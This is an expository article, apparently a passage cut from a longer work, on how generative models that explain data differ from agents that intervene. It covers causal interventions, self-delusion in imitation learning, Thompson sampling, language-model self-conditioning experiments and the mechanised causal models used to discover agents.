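# The difference between a generative model that explains data and an agent that intervenes in the process generating it

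## Models, interventions and agents

A generative model is a probability distribution over observations that can be used to predict or simulate data. An agent selects actions based on what it has observed, and those actions change the process that produces its later observations. Extreme cases, such as a table of tide probabilities and a sailor, are easy to tell apart, but the distinction is harder to draw in general because an agent may contain a generative model and people can act on a generative model's output. Statisticians, computer scientists and philosophers of causation have drawn it in several ways, using a shared set of concepts.

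The *data-generating process* is whatever in the world produces the observations. Suppose an observer on a street notes every few minutes whether it is raining, whether car windshields are wet and whether the wipers are on. These notes are the data. The data-generating process consists of the weather, the windshields and the drivers, who turn on their wipers when rain wets the glass. A generative model of the data assigns a probability to each of the eight possible combinations of answers. Many generative models also contain hidden variables, which stand for things nobody recorded, such as a passing weather front.

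One predicts with such a model by *conditioning* it, which means learning that a variable X had the value x and updating the probabilities of everything else. The probability of Y given X=x is written P(Y | X=x). For example, learning that the wipers are on makes rain more probable, and the model gives the new probability.

### Prediction and compression

One standard measure of how well a generative model explains a set of data is the number of bits needed to write the data down with the model's help. Better predictions give a shorter code. An outcome to which the model gave probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2 and 3 bits for a probability of 1/8. Suppose that 90 out of 100 days were dry. If a forecaster put the chance of a dry day at 0.9 every morning, each dry day takes 0.15 bits and each wet day takes 3.32, for a total of about 47 bits. If the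 forecaster said 0.5 every morning, the total is 100 bits.

Arithmetic coding turns probabilities into codes of nearly this length. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) explains it step by step. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it into segments, one for each possible first symbol, with widths equal to the model's probabilities for those symbols. It keeps the segment for the symbol that occurred, divides that segment in the same way for the second symbol, and continues to the end of the sequence. The width of the last segment is the product of the probabilities of the symbols that occurred, which is the model's probability p for the whole sequence. A binary fraction that identifies a segment of width p needs about −log₂ p digits. A receiver with the same model repeats the divisions to recover the symbols.

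The average length of such a code is the cross-entropy, which developers minimise when they train a language model to predict the next word. Conversely, any compressor defines a predictor that gives each sequence the probability 2 to the power of minus its compressed length. Delétang and colleagues used the file compressor gzip in this way to generate data.

They also ran arithmetic coding on the predictions of Chinchilla, a language model trained mostly on text. This shrank image patches to 43.4% of their original size and speech recordings to 16.4%, compared with 58.5% for the image format PNG and 30.3% for the audio format FLAC. These figures leave out the bits needed to store the model. When the researchers included those bits for a smaller model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, the total was more than fourteen times the size of the original data. A full account therefore adds the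 bits that describe the model to the bits that describe the data using the model. This total is a *description length*. Its ideal form is the data's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs the data.

### Interventions and causal models

A short code for the notebook still leaves something out. The textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) points out that the joint distribution of rain, wet windshields and running wipers fits equally well with a world in which wipers wet the glass and wet glass brings on a shower. To find out which way the causes run, someone has to change something, for instance by drenching the windshields with a hose and then checking whether rain has become any more likely. (It won't have, though the wipers may well come on.)

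This is an *intervention*, which sets a variable from outside so that its usual causes no longer determine it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation do(X=x) for it. P(Y | X=x) is the probability of Y among cases where X happened to equal x, while P(Y | do(X=x)) is the probability of Y when somebody sets X to x in every case. *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (Mooij, Peters and colleagues, 2014) uses this notation to define causation: X causes Y if setting X to some value x gives Y a different distribution from setting it to some other value x′.

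A *structural causal model* is a generative model with enough extra structure to yield both kinds of probability. As Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021) define it in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, it has four parts:

- background variables U, whose values come from outside the model;
- the variables V that the model is about;
- for each variable in V, a function that computes its value from its direct causes and from background variables;
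- a probability distribution over U.

Repeatedly drawing values for U and running the functions in causal order produces results that follow the *observational distribution*, the probabilities of what one sees when nobody intervenes. The intervention do(X=x) replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves everything else unchanged. Running the modified model in the same way produces results that follow the *interventional distribution*.

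Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, give an example of a clinic in which the two distributions recommend opposite treatments. Age, U, is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Physicians give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of patients, those with U of 0.8 or more, and treatment 1 to everyone else. A patient on treatment 0 recovers if U is below 0.4, and a patient on treatment 1 recovers if U is below 0.4 − η, where η is between 0 and 0.4. If η is 0.1, the clinic's records show that 37.5% of patients on treatment 1 recovered (0.3 out of 0.8) and that nobody on treatment 0 did, so treatment 1 looks far better. But if the physicians' rule were replaced with one that gave everyone the same treatment, treatment 0 would cure 40% of patients and treatment 1 would cure 30%. The records are misleading because age influences both the treatment and the recovery. Age is therefore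 a *confounder*, a common cause that makes one variable informative about another for reasons unrelated to the effect of one on the other.

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) sorts questions about a system into three levels, which correspond to seeing, doing and imagining, and the clinic has an answer at each level.

| Level | Question about the clinic | Answer |
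|---|---|---|
| Seeing (association) | What share of the patients who got treatment 1 recovered? | 37.5% |
| Doing (intervention) | What share would recover if everyone got treatment 1? | 30% |
| Imagining (counterfactuals) | Of the patients who got treatment 1 and did not recover, what share would have recovered on treatment 0? | 20% |

The last figure comes from inferring U from each patient's treatment and outcome. Patients who got treatment 1 and did not recover have U between 0.3 and 0.8, and treatment 0 would have cured those with U below 0.4, a fifth of them. No trial could measure this share directly, since nobody can treat the same patient again from the start. Pearl holds that answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one, and Bareinboim and colleagues prove a theorem to that effect.

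### Two causal stories for one table

The clinic's records mislead someone who does not know about age. But a model can give the wrong answer about an intervention even when it fits the records perfectly and no variable is missing, as a simpler case shows.

Let X be a fair coin, and let Y be a coin that agrees with X 90% of the time. Both coins are heads with probability 0.45, both are tails with probability 0.45, and each of the two mixed pairs has probability 0.05. In one structural causal model, X causes Y: X is a fair toss, and Y copies it with a 10% chance of error. In a rival model, Y causes X: Y is a fair toss, and X copies it with the same chance of error. Both models give the same probabilities for all four pairs, so they make the same predictions. For example, if X is heads, both give Y a 0.9 probability of heads. They also compress the data equally well. A matching pair takes 1.15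 bits and a mixed pair 4.32, for an average of 1.47 bits per pair, compared with 2 bits if X and Y are coded as unrelated coins.

Now suppose an agent sets X to 1 by hand. If X causes Y, the step that copies X to Y still runs, so P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) is 0.9. If Y causes X, the intervention removes the step that copies Y to X, so Y remains a fair coin and P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) is 0.5.

There is a third candidate. Let a hidden fair coin Z determine both variables, with X an exact copy of Z and Y a copy with a 10% chance of error. The table is again the same; *Causal inference via algebraic geometry* (2015) uses this construction to show that a direct cause and a common cause can be observationally equivalent. Two experiments are enough to tell the three models apart:

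| Model | P(Y=1) on seeing X=1 | P(Y=1) under do(X=1) | P(X=1) under do(Y=1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Y causes X | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Hidden Z causes both | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

More records of the same kind would not help. The usual way to choose between models is maximum likelihood, which picks the model that gives the data the highest probability. *Bivariate Causal Discovery using Bayesian Model Selection* (2023) notes that this method cannot separate causal models that allow the same distributions. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) gives a less artificial example. Countries with more storks have more births. Storks might bring babies, babies might attract storks, or economic development might influence both, and the observations cannot distinguish these explanations without further assumptions.

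Suppose a ticket pays $100 if Y comes up 1, and its holder can pay to have X set to 1 before the draw. If X causes Y, setting X to 1 raises the chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.9, so it is worth up to $40. Under either of the other models, it doesn't change the chance of winning and is worth nothing. Someone who only wants to guess Y after seeing X doesn't need to know which model is true.

"Explaining the data" can mean giving the data a high probability, and hence a short code. In that sense, the three models explain the table equally well. It can also mean identifying the mechanism that produced the data, and at most one of the three does that.

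In *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference*, Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner (2025) argue that predicting the effect of an intervention requires only ordinary probability. They consider the do-operator a convenient shorthand that can be replaced by a joint distribution over every setting of interest. In their example, people with worse headaches take more aspirin and also suffer for longer, so a survey can link higher doses to longer headaches even when the drug works. They use separate sets of variables for people who choose their own dose and people who are assigned one, and assume that severity and dose determine the length of a headache in the same way in both groups. Standard probability theory then gives the effect of an assigned dose.

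This works, and it shows that the definition of a generative model does not rule out causal knowledge, because a distribution over both settings is still a probability distribution. But the coin table alone still can't be used to predict what happens when somebody sets X. To extend the table to that setting, the modeller has to decide whether the chance of Y given X or the chance of X given Y stays the same, and nothing in the table favours either choice. Mlodozeniec and colleagues say that causal questions call for substantial assumptions, and they regard their disagreement with Pearl as mainly about terminology. The important difference is between a model of the observed setting alone and a model that also covers what happens after an intervention, whatever notation it uses.

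### Agents

In the minimal definition, an agent and its environment interact in a loop. The environment produces an observation, the agent responds with an action, and the next observation may depend on all the observations and actions so far. The agent chooses its actions using a *policy*, a rule that maps the history of observations and actions to the next action or, as in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), to a probability distribution over possible next actions.

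This definition is very broad. The environment's half of the loop is also a rule that maps histories to probabilities of the next observation, and *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) notes that the two halves are formally symmetric. Swapping the labels "action" and "observation" turns every environment into an agent. By this standard, a room is an agent that produces temperatures in response to the thermostat's switching, and a device that ignores its input and tosses a coin is an agent too. Stricter definitions exist, but the minimal one is useful because it leaves room to separate three things that people often confuse.

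A cold thermometer in a thimble of warm water cools the water and so changes the process that generates its readings, but nothing has selected that change from among alternatives. Schölkopf and colleagues stress that interventions in the formal sense also need not be deliberate actions in pursuit of a goal.

A program that imitates a human driver steers in response to the road, and its steering influences what its camera records next. Yet it may choose each movement only because the human driver would probably have made it. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes two uses for the probability distribution of an expert's next action given the history. The distribution can be used to predict the expert, or a machine can sample an action from it and carry that action out in the expert's place. The paper also shows that the second use can go badly wrong.

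A planner compares the expected effects of each available action and chooses the action with the best ones. Formally, it picks the action a that maximizes the sum over outcomes y of P(y | do(a)) × u(y), where u(y) is the value it places on y. If a planner in the clinic used P(y | a) instead of P(y | do(a)), it would choose treatment 1 for everyone and cure 30% of patients rather than 40%.

### Four views and four questions

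There are four main views of what separates a model that explains data from an agent that intervenes in the process that generates the data. According to the causal view, an agent must reason about its own actions as interventions, not as evidence about hidden facts that did not influence them. On the adaptive view, a system is an agent if it adapts to the consequences of its actions, so that different consequences would have led it to behave differently. On the unifying view, explaining and acting are two ways in which a single process brings a model and its observations into agreement. Defenders of the non-agentic predictor hold that a system can explain the world, including the agents in it, without being an agent, as long as the effects of releasing its predictions do not influence how training selects it.

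These views disagree on four questions. Can observation alone reveal causes, and if so, under what assumptions? Must a learner intervene itself, or can it learn as much from a record of someone else's interventions? Does acting well require a causal model, or could a policy learned by trial and error do without one? Does a predictor become an agent when its predictions change the outcomes it predicts?

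## The view that acting must be reasoned about differently from observing

The planner in the clinic would misread other people's choices. A system that has learned from other people's choices can also misread its own, by treating them as though someone better informed had made them. Ortega and colleagues call this *self-delusion*. The system takes its own action as evidence about hidden facts that did not influence the action. Their remedy is the central rule of the causal view, that a system should treat its own outputs as interventions and condition only on what reaches it from outside.

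They illustrate the error with an imaginary fast-food chatbot that tells a customer cheeseburgers are on the menu. The customer says the menu has tacos instead, and the chatbot agrees, but when the customer asks again, it goes back to cheeseburgers. The chatbot is treating its own earlier statement as if someone who had read the menu had written it.

### The prize-or-frog problem

One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, and each arrangement is equally likely. An expert who knows where the prize is opens the right box every time. A model learns from records of many such openings, which list the box opened and what was in it, but not what the expert knew. Half the records read "box 1, prize" and half read "box 2, prize".

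The model works well as a predictor. Before the expert opens a box, the model gives each box a probability of 1/2. Once the expert opens box 1, the model predicts with certainty that the prize is inside. This prediction is correct because the expert opens box 1 only when the prize is there.

Now the model chooses a box instead of the expert. It still gives each box a probability of 1/2, so it samples one, say box 1. If it conditions on this choice as it did on the expert's, it again predicts a prize with certainty, and it would have done the same for box 2. But the box it chooses will contain a frog half the time.

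Let Θ be the location of the prize and A the box that someone opens. Θ is a confounder, since it influences both the expert's choice and what is in the chosen box. Conditioning on A=1 gives

P(prize | A=1) = Σ P(prize | θ, A=1) × P(θ | A=1) = 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1,

where the sum runs over the two locations. The intervention do(A=1) cuts the link from Θ to A, so the choice carries no information about Θ, and P(θ) replaces P(θ | A=1):

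P(prize | do(A=1)) = Σ P(prize | θ, A=1) × P(θ) = 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2.

*A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions* (Ortega and Braun, 2009) had already made the point with the example of a statistician who fits a model to some data and draws a simulated sample from it. She would never add the sample to her data, because it only reflects what the model already contains. If the source of the data then produces new data in response to her sample, she has to include the sample in her calculations, but she still must not count it as evidence about the source. She can do both by treating the sample as an intervention, which affects the data that follow but provides no evidence about what came before.

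Self-delusion interferes with later evidence, as an example with an imperfect expert shows. Suppose the expert picks the right box 90% of the time. The model picks box 1 at random, and before anyone opens it, a clue that is right 70% of the time points to box 2. The odds on box 1 start at 1 to 1. If an expert had picked box 1, that choice would multiply the odds by 0.9/0.1, or 9. The clue multiplies them by 0.3/0.7, or 3/7. Conditioning on the choice uses both factors and gives odds of 27 to 7, a probability of 0.79 that the prize is in box 1. Treating the choice as an intervention leaves out the 9 and gives odds of 3 to 7, a probability of 0.30.

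The figure of 0.79 is correct for someone who has watched the expert pick box 1, but wrong for a model that has just picked box 1 at random. Suppose the model can still switch to whichever box it rates more probable. If it conditions on its own pick, it keeps its box whatever the clue is and wins half the time. If it treats the pick as an intervention, it follows the clue and wins 70% of the time. A conditioning model would need three such clues against its box before it switched.

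### From one choice to many

Over many rounds, an imitator that conditions on everything samples its next action from P(A | past actions, past observations). Ortega and colleagues replace this with

P(A | do(past actions), past observations).

This distribution is a weighted average of what the expert would do for each possible value of the hidden facts θ. The weight on each θ starts at its prior probability, and every observation multiplies it by the probability of that observation given θ and the history so far. Actions add no such factor, so the agent learns only from the effects of its actions, not from having chosen them. Actions still matter because what an observation implies about θ depends on the action that preceded it.

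The rule was earlier called the *Bayesian control rule* and can be derived in terms of code length. Ortega and Braun (2008), in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, start with a set of possible environments and a specialist controller for each. They look for the single controller closest on average to the right specialist, measuring distance by the extra bits needed to encode actions and observations with the wrong probabilities. The solution is the ordinary Bayesian predictor for a passive observer, and the Bayesian control rule for a controller whose past actions are treated as interventions. The aim, according to *Convergence of Bayesian Control Rule* (2010), is to predict observations as the effects of actions, instead of predicting actions and observations alike.

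The agent can easily sample from the weighted average by picking one value of θ at random, with probability equal to its current weight, and then doing what the expert would do if that θ were true. This is *Thompson sampling*, a method from 1933 for playing a slot machine whose levers pay out at different unknown rates (a *multi-armed bandit*). For each lever, the player draws a possible payout rate from a Beta distribution with parameters r+1 and f+1, where r and f are the lever's past wins and losses. The player then pulls the lever with the highest draw. A lever with few pulls has a wide distribution, so it sometimes gets the highest draw, which makes the player explore. Thompson sampling was known as a useful heuristic, and Ortega and Braun (2013) argue in *Generalized Thompson sampling for sequential decision-making and causal inference* that it follows from Bayesian reasoning about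 which policy is best.

Ortega and colleagues compare the two ways of updating on a bandit with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. From these numbers one can work out what a single pull of arm 3 does to the odds that arm 3, and not some other given arm, is the best:

| Result of pulling arm 3 | Change in odds when conditioning | Change in odds when intervening |
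|---|---|---|
| Reward | multiplied by 18 | multiplied by 3 |
| No reward | multiplied by 2 | divided by 3 |

An agent that conditions on its own pulls becomes more confident in an arm even when the arm gives no reward, because the pull counts as evidence for the arm by a factor of 6 and the failure counts against it by only a factor of 3. The delusion therefore grows with each pull, whereas in the clue example it was a fixed error that enough evidence could outweigh. In two of the three 20-pull conditioning runs printed in the paper, the agent settled on a wrong arm. In all three intervening runs, it tried several arms and ended up mostly on the best one.

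### When the rule works

The Bayesian control rule does not always find the right policy, but Ortega and Braun prove that it does for a finite set of environments if two conditions hold. First, evidence against a wrong hypothesis must build up at a reasonably steady rate, without depending too much on luck in a particular run. Second, any hypothesis that makes the same predictions as the truth while the agent follows the truly best policy must also recommend that policy. Otherwise, the agent might never collect the evidence to choose between them.

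They also tested it on ten-lever bandits, over 1,000 runs of 1,000 pulls. It earned less than Gittins indices in the early pulls but eventually did as well. Gittins indices are a strategy that gathers information optimally, but they took hours to compute in advance. A simpler method, which usually pulls the lever with the best record and occasionally tries one at random, levelled off at choosing the best lever about 60% of the time.

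A two-button example from the same paper shows a weakness of the rule. In one environment, pressing A k times in a row earns a reward, and pressing B sends the agent back to the start. In the other, the buttons swap roles. Nothing distinguishes the two until the first reward, so the rule keeps choosing A or B with equal probability, and it takes about 2^k presses to produce a long enough run by chance. A controller that planned its experiments could identify the environment by pressing A k times. When k is 20, that takes 20 presses instead of roughly a million.

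The trouble comes from drawing a new hypothesis at every step. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, study a version that keeps each hypothesis long enough to cover most of the agent's discounted future reward. They assume only that the true environment belongs to a countable set of candidates, and show that the expected shortfall from the best possible policy shrinks to zero. This shortfall is measured from the agent's current situation, so an agent that has made an irreversible mistake can still satisfy the theorem by acting optimally afterwards. To show that the average loss per step, including past mistakes, also shrinks to zero, they have to assume that the agent can recover from its errors.

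All of this assumes that the causal structure is known. Suppose a stagehand waits to see which box somebody opens and slips the prize into it. The records look the same as before, but the choice now influences where the prize is, and P(prize | do(A=1)) is 1. (The records also fit a world in which both boxes always hold prizes.) A model of the records alone does not identify which of these worlds produced them, for the same reason that the coin table in the previous section did not determine what happens when somebody sets X. Ortega and colleagues conclude that imitating people requires knowing the reasons for their actions. How far data can reveal such structure is a separate question.

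Ortega and Braun argue that standard control methods already follow the rule without stating it, which is why engineers could build adaptive controllers for decades without worrying about causality. In conventional control theory, the probability model leaves out the controller. It gives a separate distribution over outcomes for each action and assigns no probability to the action itself, so the action cannot serve as evidence about anything. This seems right, and it limits the threat of self-delusion to systems that have learned a single distribution over actions and observations together and then generate actions from it. A language model that predicts both sides of a conversation is such a system.

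### Training a network to follow the rule

A network that predicts the next symbol in a sequence outputs that symbol's probability given all earlier ones. It has no setting that changes a past symbol from an observation, x, to an intervention, do(x). Ortega and colleagues say that x and do(x) are, for practical purposes, different symbols, and that the network has to learn about each separately. Three past binary symbols can form 8 histories if all are observations, but 64 if each can be an observation or an intervention.

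Their solution is a training procedure that uses two kinds of error signal. The agent practices on many tasks in turn:

1. The trainer draws a task θ at random and shows it to an expert but not to the agent.
2. On its turn to act, the agent assigns probabilities to the expert's next action, samples an action from those probabilities and carries it out.
3. The expert names the action that it would have taken at that point. The agent incurs a loss of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the expert's action. The trainer then discards the expert's answer.
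4. The environment responds to what the agent did. The agent incurs a loss of −log q, where q is the probability it gave to that response.

The loss in step 3 is the *counterfactual* signal because the expert's action was not taken, and the loss in step 4 is the *factual* signal because the observation occurred.

The procedure works because the agent never sees θ and so can't base its actions on it. In the histories the agent trains on, an action is therefore informative only through its effects. In the noisy version of the box problem, the prize is in box 1 in 30% of the practice rounds in which the agent picks box 1 and the clue then points to box 2. An expert who is right 90% of the time will name box 1 in 34% of those rounds (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1), and the agent learns this probability. A network trained on recordings, in which the expert made the first choice too, would predict a 74%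 chance that the expert picks box 1 again.

DAgger, an older imitation learning method, also asks an expert what to do in situations the learner has got itself into. It is meant to prepare the learner for situations that the expert's demonstrations rarely include, and a learner that already predicted the expert perfectly would gain little from it. But when some facts are hidden from the learner, even a perfect predictor needs the expert's corrections.

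The procedure requires an expert who knows θ and is available throughout training. But language models learn mostly from records of people who can't be consulted during training. If the agent deviates from a recording, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. The trainer might look for another recording that begins with the agent's action, but that one may come from a task with a different θ. More recordings of the same kind do not help, and Ortega and colleagues leave the problem open.

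If the model observes θ, then P(O | θ, A) and P(O | θ, do(A)) are equal, and conditioning on its own actions does no harm. It does little harm if the model's observations soon reveal θ. Ortega and colleagues accept that self-delusion will have little effect in many domains, and they expect trouble mainly where the observations are ambiguous and the agent cannot collect more. They give an argument and a small simulation, but do not measure how often trained networks make the error.

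### Learning from one's own outputs

Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, find a remedy that works without an expert, which is to retrain the predictor on records of its own actions and their outcomes. After a few hundred random openings in the prize-or-frog problem, each box has yielded a prize half the time, so a model trained on the new records predicts a prize with probability 1/2. Ordinary conditioning now gives the right answer because nobody who knew θ chose the boxes in these records.

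The proof assumes that the hidden facts vary independently of the agent's choice and that the real outcome goes into the record. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a language model's text ends up in the corpus for the next round of training, the model will only confirm its own delusions. The two papers do not conflict, because uncorrected model text fails the second condition. It contains the model's wrong guess but not the real outcome.

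To test the remedy, Douglas and colleagues built a padlock game with 15 switches. The first ten digits of the code never change, and the last five are random. The experts in the training data know the whole code and open the lock without a wrong move. A small transformer trained on their games learns the first ten digits, and it also learns that the lock opens once a player has set the last five switches. When the transformer plays, it has to guess those five digits, but it still predicts that the lock will open.

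The researchers measured the delusion by the divergence between the network's probability that the lock would open and the true probability. After training on expert games, the divergence was 1.3863, about the same as for a model that is certain of an event whose true probability is 1/4. Further training on the network's own games reduced it to 0.1773. The share of locks opened rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, so the network had become much better at predicting its own failures but only slightly better at avoiding them. A third network, trained on random moves instead of expert games, opened 0.05%, so the expert games helped considerably despite the delusion they caused.

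### Predictor-policy incoherence

The same paper describes a second error, in which the hidden fact is what sort of player is making the moves. This error can occur even when nothing about the environment is hidden.

A player lays down three cards, each a diamond or a heart. Three diamonds always win. Any sequence that begins with a heart wins half the time, and any sequence that begins with a diamond but includes a heart always loses. The best strategy is to play three diamonds.

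Suppose a model learns from players who choose every card at random. They win a quarter of the games they open with a diamond and half of those they open with a heart, so a third of their wins begin with a diamond and two thirds with a heart. If someone turns the model into an agent by sampling the card a player would lay down given that the player goes on to win, it opens with a heart two thirds of the time.

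Yet this agent would do well after a diamond. Only one continuation wins from there, so conditioning on a win makes it play diamonds to the end. The model's estimate of 1/4 is accurate for the players in the data but much too low for the agent built from the model. The agent chooses its first move as if a less competent player would make the rest, so it is too cautious about plans that need several good moves in a row. Douglas and colleagues call this mismatch between the model's predictions and the agent's behavior *predictor-policy incoherence*, and measure it by how far the model's action probabilities shift when it conditions on success.

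Training on the agent's own games helps here as well. If the trainer keeps only the games that the agent wins and fits the model to those, the odds of opening with a diamond double each time:

| Rounds of retraining | Chance of opening with a diamond | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| 3 | 4/5 | 9/10 |

Douglas and colleagues prove that this process leads to an optimal policy in any finite game that ends in a win or a loss, if the original players sometimes try every available move.

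In the tic-tac-toe experiment, a transformer learned from all 255,168 possible games and then played to win against an opponent who moved at random, with a draw counting as half a win. Two rounds of training on its own games raised its average score from 0.71 to 0.83 when it went first and from 0.62 to 0.68 when it went second. Measured incoherence dipped after the first round but rose again after the second, ending slightly higher than it began in games where the model went first. This does not refute the theory, which predicts a decline only in the limit. But the experiment gives little reason to attribute the better play to a fall in incoherence, since practice on well-played games might improve a player in other ways.

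### Language models trained on their own actions

Douglas and colleagues point out that the usual methods for turning a language model into an assistant, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, already train the model on its own outputs. If their account is right, models trained heavily this way should be less prone to both errors. Experiments published since bear on this prediction, although none was designed to test it.

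Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave language models a list of words with a number attached to each. On every turn the model had to look up a word and add its number to a running total. The researchers altered the record of the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong. They scored each turn only on whether the model added correctly to the previous total, so earlier mistakes did not count against it. Even so, the more errors the record contained, the worse the models did at turn 100. Very large models such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the record had no errors, but they too got worse as the share of errors rose.

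Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning* and suggest that it comes from training models to produce the likeliest continuation of a text. A text full of arithmetic mistakes probably has a careless author, who will probably make more. On this reading, the hidden fact is the author's competence, and the error is closely related to predictor-policy incoherence. This also fits Douglas and colleagues' claim that a bigger predictor would not solve the problem, because it is correct to predict more mistakes from a careless author.

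The effect disappeared in versions of the Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. The retraining account predicts this result, but Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have shifted the models from continuing the text toward getting the answer right. Or the doctored answers may not have influenced the models, since each turn began without the reasoning from earlier turns, and the new reasoning did not refer back to previous answers. The second explanation is supported by the finding that removing earlier turns from the record also helped models that do not reason at length. Telling those models to check their own work did not fully remove the effect.

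The difficulty of each step matters too. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that Qwen3 models could keep a written counter going where they failed to keep a running total, and attributes the difference to the counter only ever going up by 1.

The closest parallel to the five-armed bandit comes from *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025). The researchers showed Google's Gemma 2 models a history of button presses and rewards in which one of ten buttons appeared repeatedly, then asked for the next press. The 2-billion-parameter model chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, even when its rewards were low. An agent would do the same if it treated past presses as evidence of what a knowledgeable player would do, and the researchers attribute the habit to pretraining by imitation. But a crude tendency to copy repeated text would produce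 the same choices. The 27-billion-parameter model chose the frequent button only 14% of the time, so size alone removed most of the habit in this case, which is some evidence against self-delusion as the explanation.

The larger model instead settled early on the best button it had found so far, and over 50 presses it tried only about 65% of the ten buttons. Reinforcement learning on the models' own reasoning and actions made them explore more, but still less than they should. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) describes language models that matched the average performance of Thompson sampling after being trained on bandits, either by reinforcement learning or on an expert's play. But they were more likely than models without this training to stop exploring too soon and do very badly. An agent can draw the right conclusion from every reward it has seen and still stop exploring too soon, so this fault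 is different from self-delusion. Thompson sampling guards against it by continuing to try any option that still has a real chance of being the best.

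## The view that an agent is a system that adapts to the consequences of its actions

The causal view concerns what a system may infer from its own actions, not why it chose them. A program that imitates a driver can treat its past steering as interventions, as the Bayesian control rule requires, and still turn left only because the driver probably would have. On the adaptive view, an agent acts as it does because of the effects of its actions, and one can test for this by changing those effects. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit fits this definition, since it would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

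### The mouse on the ice

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares, which can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. A mouse that chooses right gets the cheese if it arrives there and the cheese is there too, or if it slips to the left and the cheese happens to be on the left:

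P(cheese | do(right)) = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70.

Choosing left succeeds the other 30% of the time. The advantage of right over left is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), or 0.4 here. It changes sign if exactly one of p and q crosses 1/2.

| p (ends up where it chose) | q (cheese on the right) | Success going right | Success going left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 30% | 70% |
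| 0.25 | 0.9 | 30% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 70% | 30% |

A mouse that goes right in the first and last rows and left in the other two is adapting to the consequences of its choice. A wind-up toy that always rolls right gets as much cheese as the mouse in the first row, so watching only that case would not show which of them adapts.

The mouse can adapt only if it can learn of the change. Suppose it sees only whether it got the cheese, and starts out 99% sure that q is still 0.9 and has not dropped to 0.1. A mouse that goes right misses the cheese 30% of the time if q is 0.9 and 70% if q is 0.1. Each miss therefore multiplies the odds of a drop by 7/3, and each success by 3/7. The mouse should switch to the left once it has had six more misses than successes.

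### Mechanism variables

An ordinary causal model of this example has three variables: the mouse's choice D, its position X and whether it gets the cheese, U. D influences X, and X influences U. The mouse's decision rule and the numbers p and q are part of the model's equations. Kenton and colleagues turn each of them into a *mechanism variable*, which determines how an ordinary variable depends on its causes. They mark these variables with a tilde, so D̃ is the decision rule, X̃ is the slipperiness of the floor and Ũ is where the cheese tends to be. In the resulting *mechanised* causal model, arrows can also run between mechanisms. Here they run from X̃ and Ũ to D̃, because the mouse's decision rule depends on both.

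Many methods for learning causal models from data assume that mechanisms are independent, so that changing one leaves the others alone. This is reasonable for the effect of altitude on air temperature, which follows the same physical law in a flat country as in a mountainous one. Kenton and colleagues point out that the assumption fails for an agent's decision rule. If the data-generating process contains a mouse, a change in where the cheese tends to be also changes how the mouse moves. A model that learned the two separately would still predict the old movements.

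The mechanised model also separates interventions by when they happen. A *pre-policy* intervention changes a mechanism before the mouse settles on a policy, so the mouse can adapt to it. A *post-policy* intervention happens too late for the mouse to adapt. Suppose someone puts the mouse in the grid repeatedly, and it learns only from earlier trials. Moving the cheese for the whole series and waiting until the mouse's behaviour settles is a pre-policy intervention. Moving it for one trial after that is a post-policy intervention, and the mouse will go right as usual. Only pre-policy interventions can show whether the mouse is an agent.

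Repetition also explains how an arrow can run from the cheese to the choice even though the choice comes first in every trial. Kenton and colleagues use the example of a player at a slot machine with several levers. The payout rates influence the first reward, which influences how the player chooses the second lever. Leaving the individual pulls out of the diagram gives a direct arrow from the payout rates to the player's rule for choosing levers.

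### Finding decisions and goals by experiment

Kenton and colleagues give algorithms that identify decisions and goals from the results of interventions. In outline, the experimenter does the following:

1. For every pair of variables, including mechanisms, hold all the others fixed, change one and see whether the other responds. If it does, draw an arrow to it.
2. For each arrow from one mechanism W̃ to another mechanism Ṽ, stop everything downstream from depending on W. See whether Ṽ still responds to W̃. If so, W matters for its own sake and not just for what it leads to.
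3. Restore those links, and stop everything downstream from depending on V. See whether Ṽ now ceases to respond to W̃. If so, V was responding for the sake of its effects.
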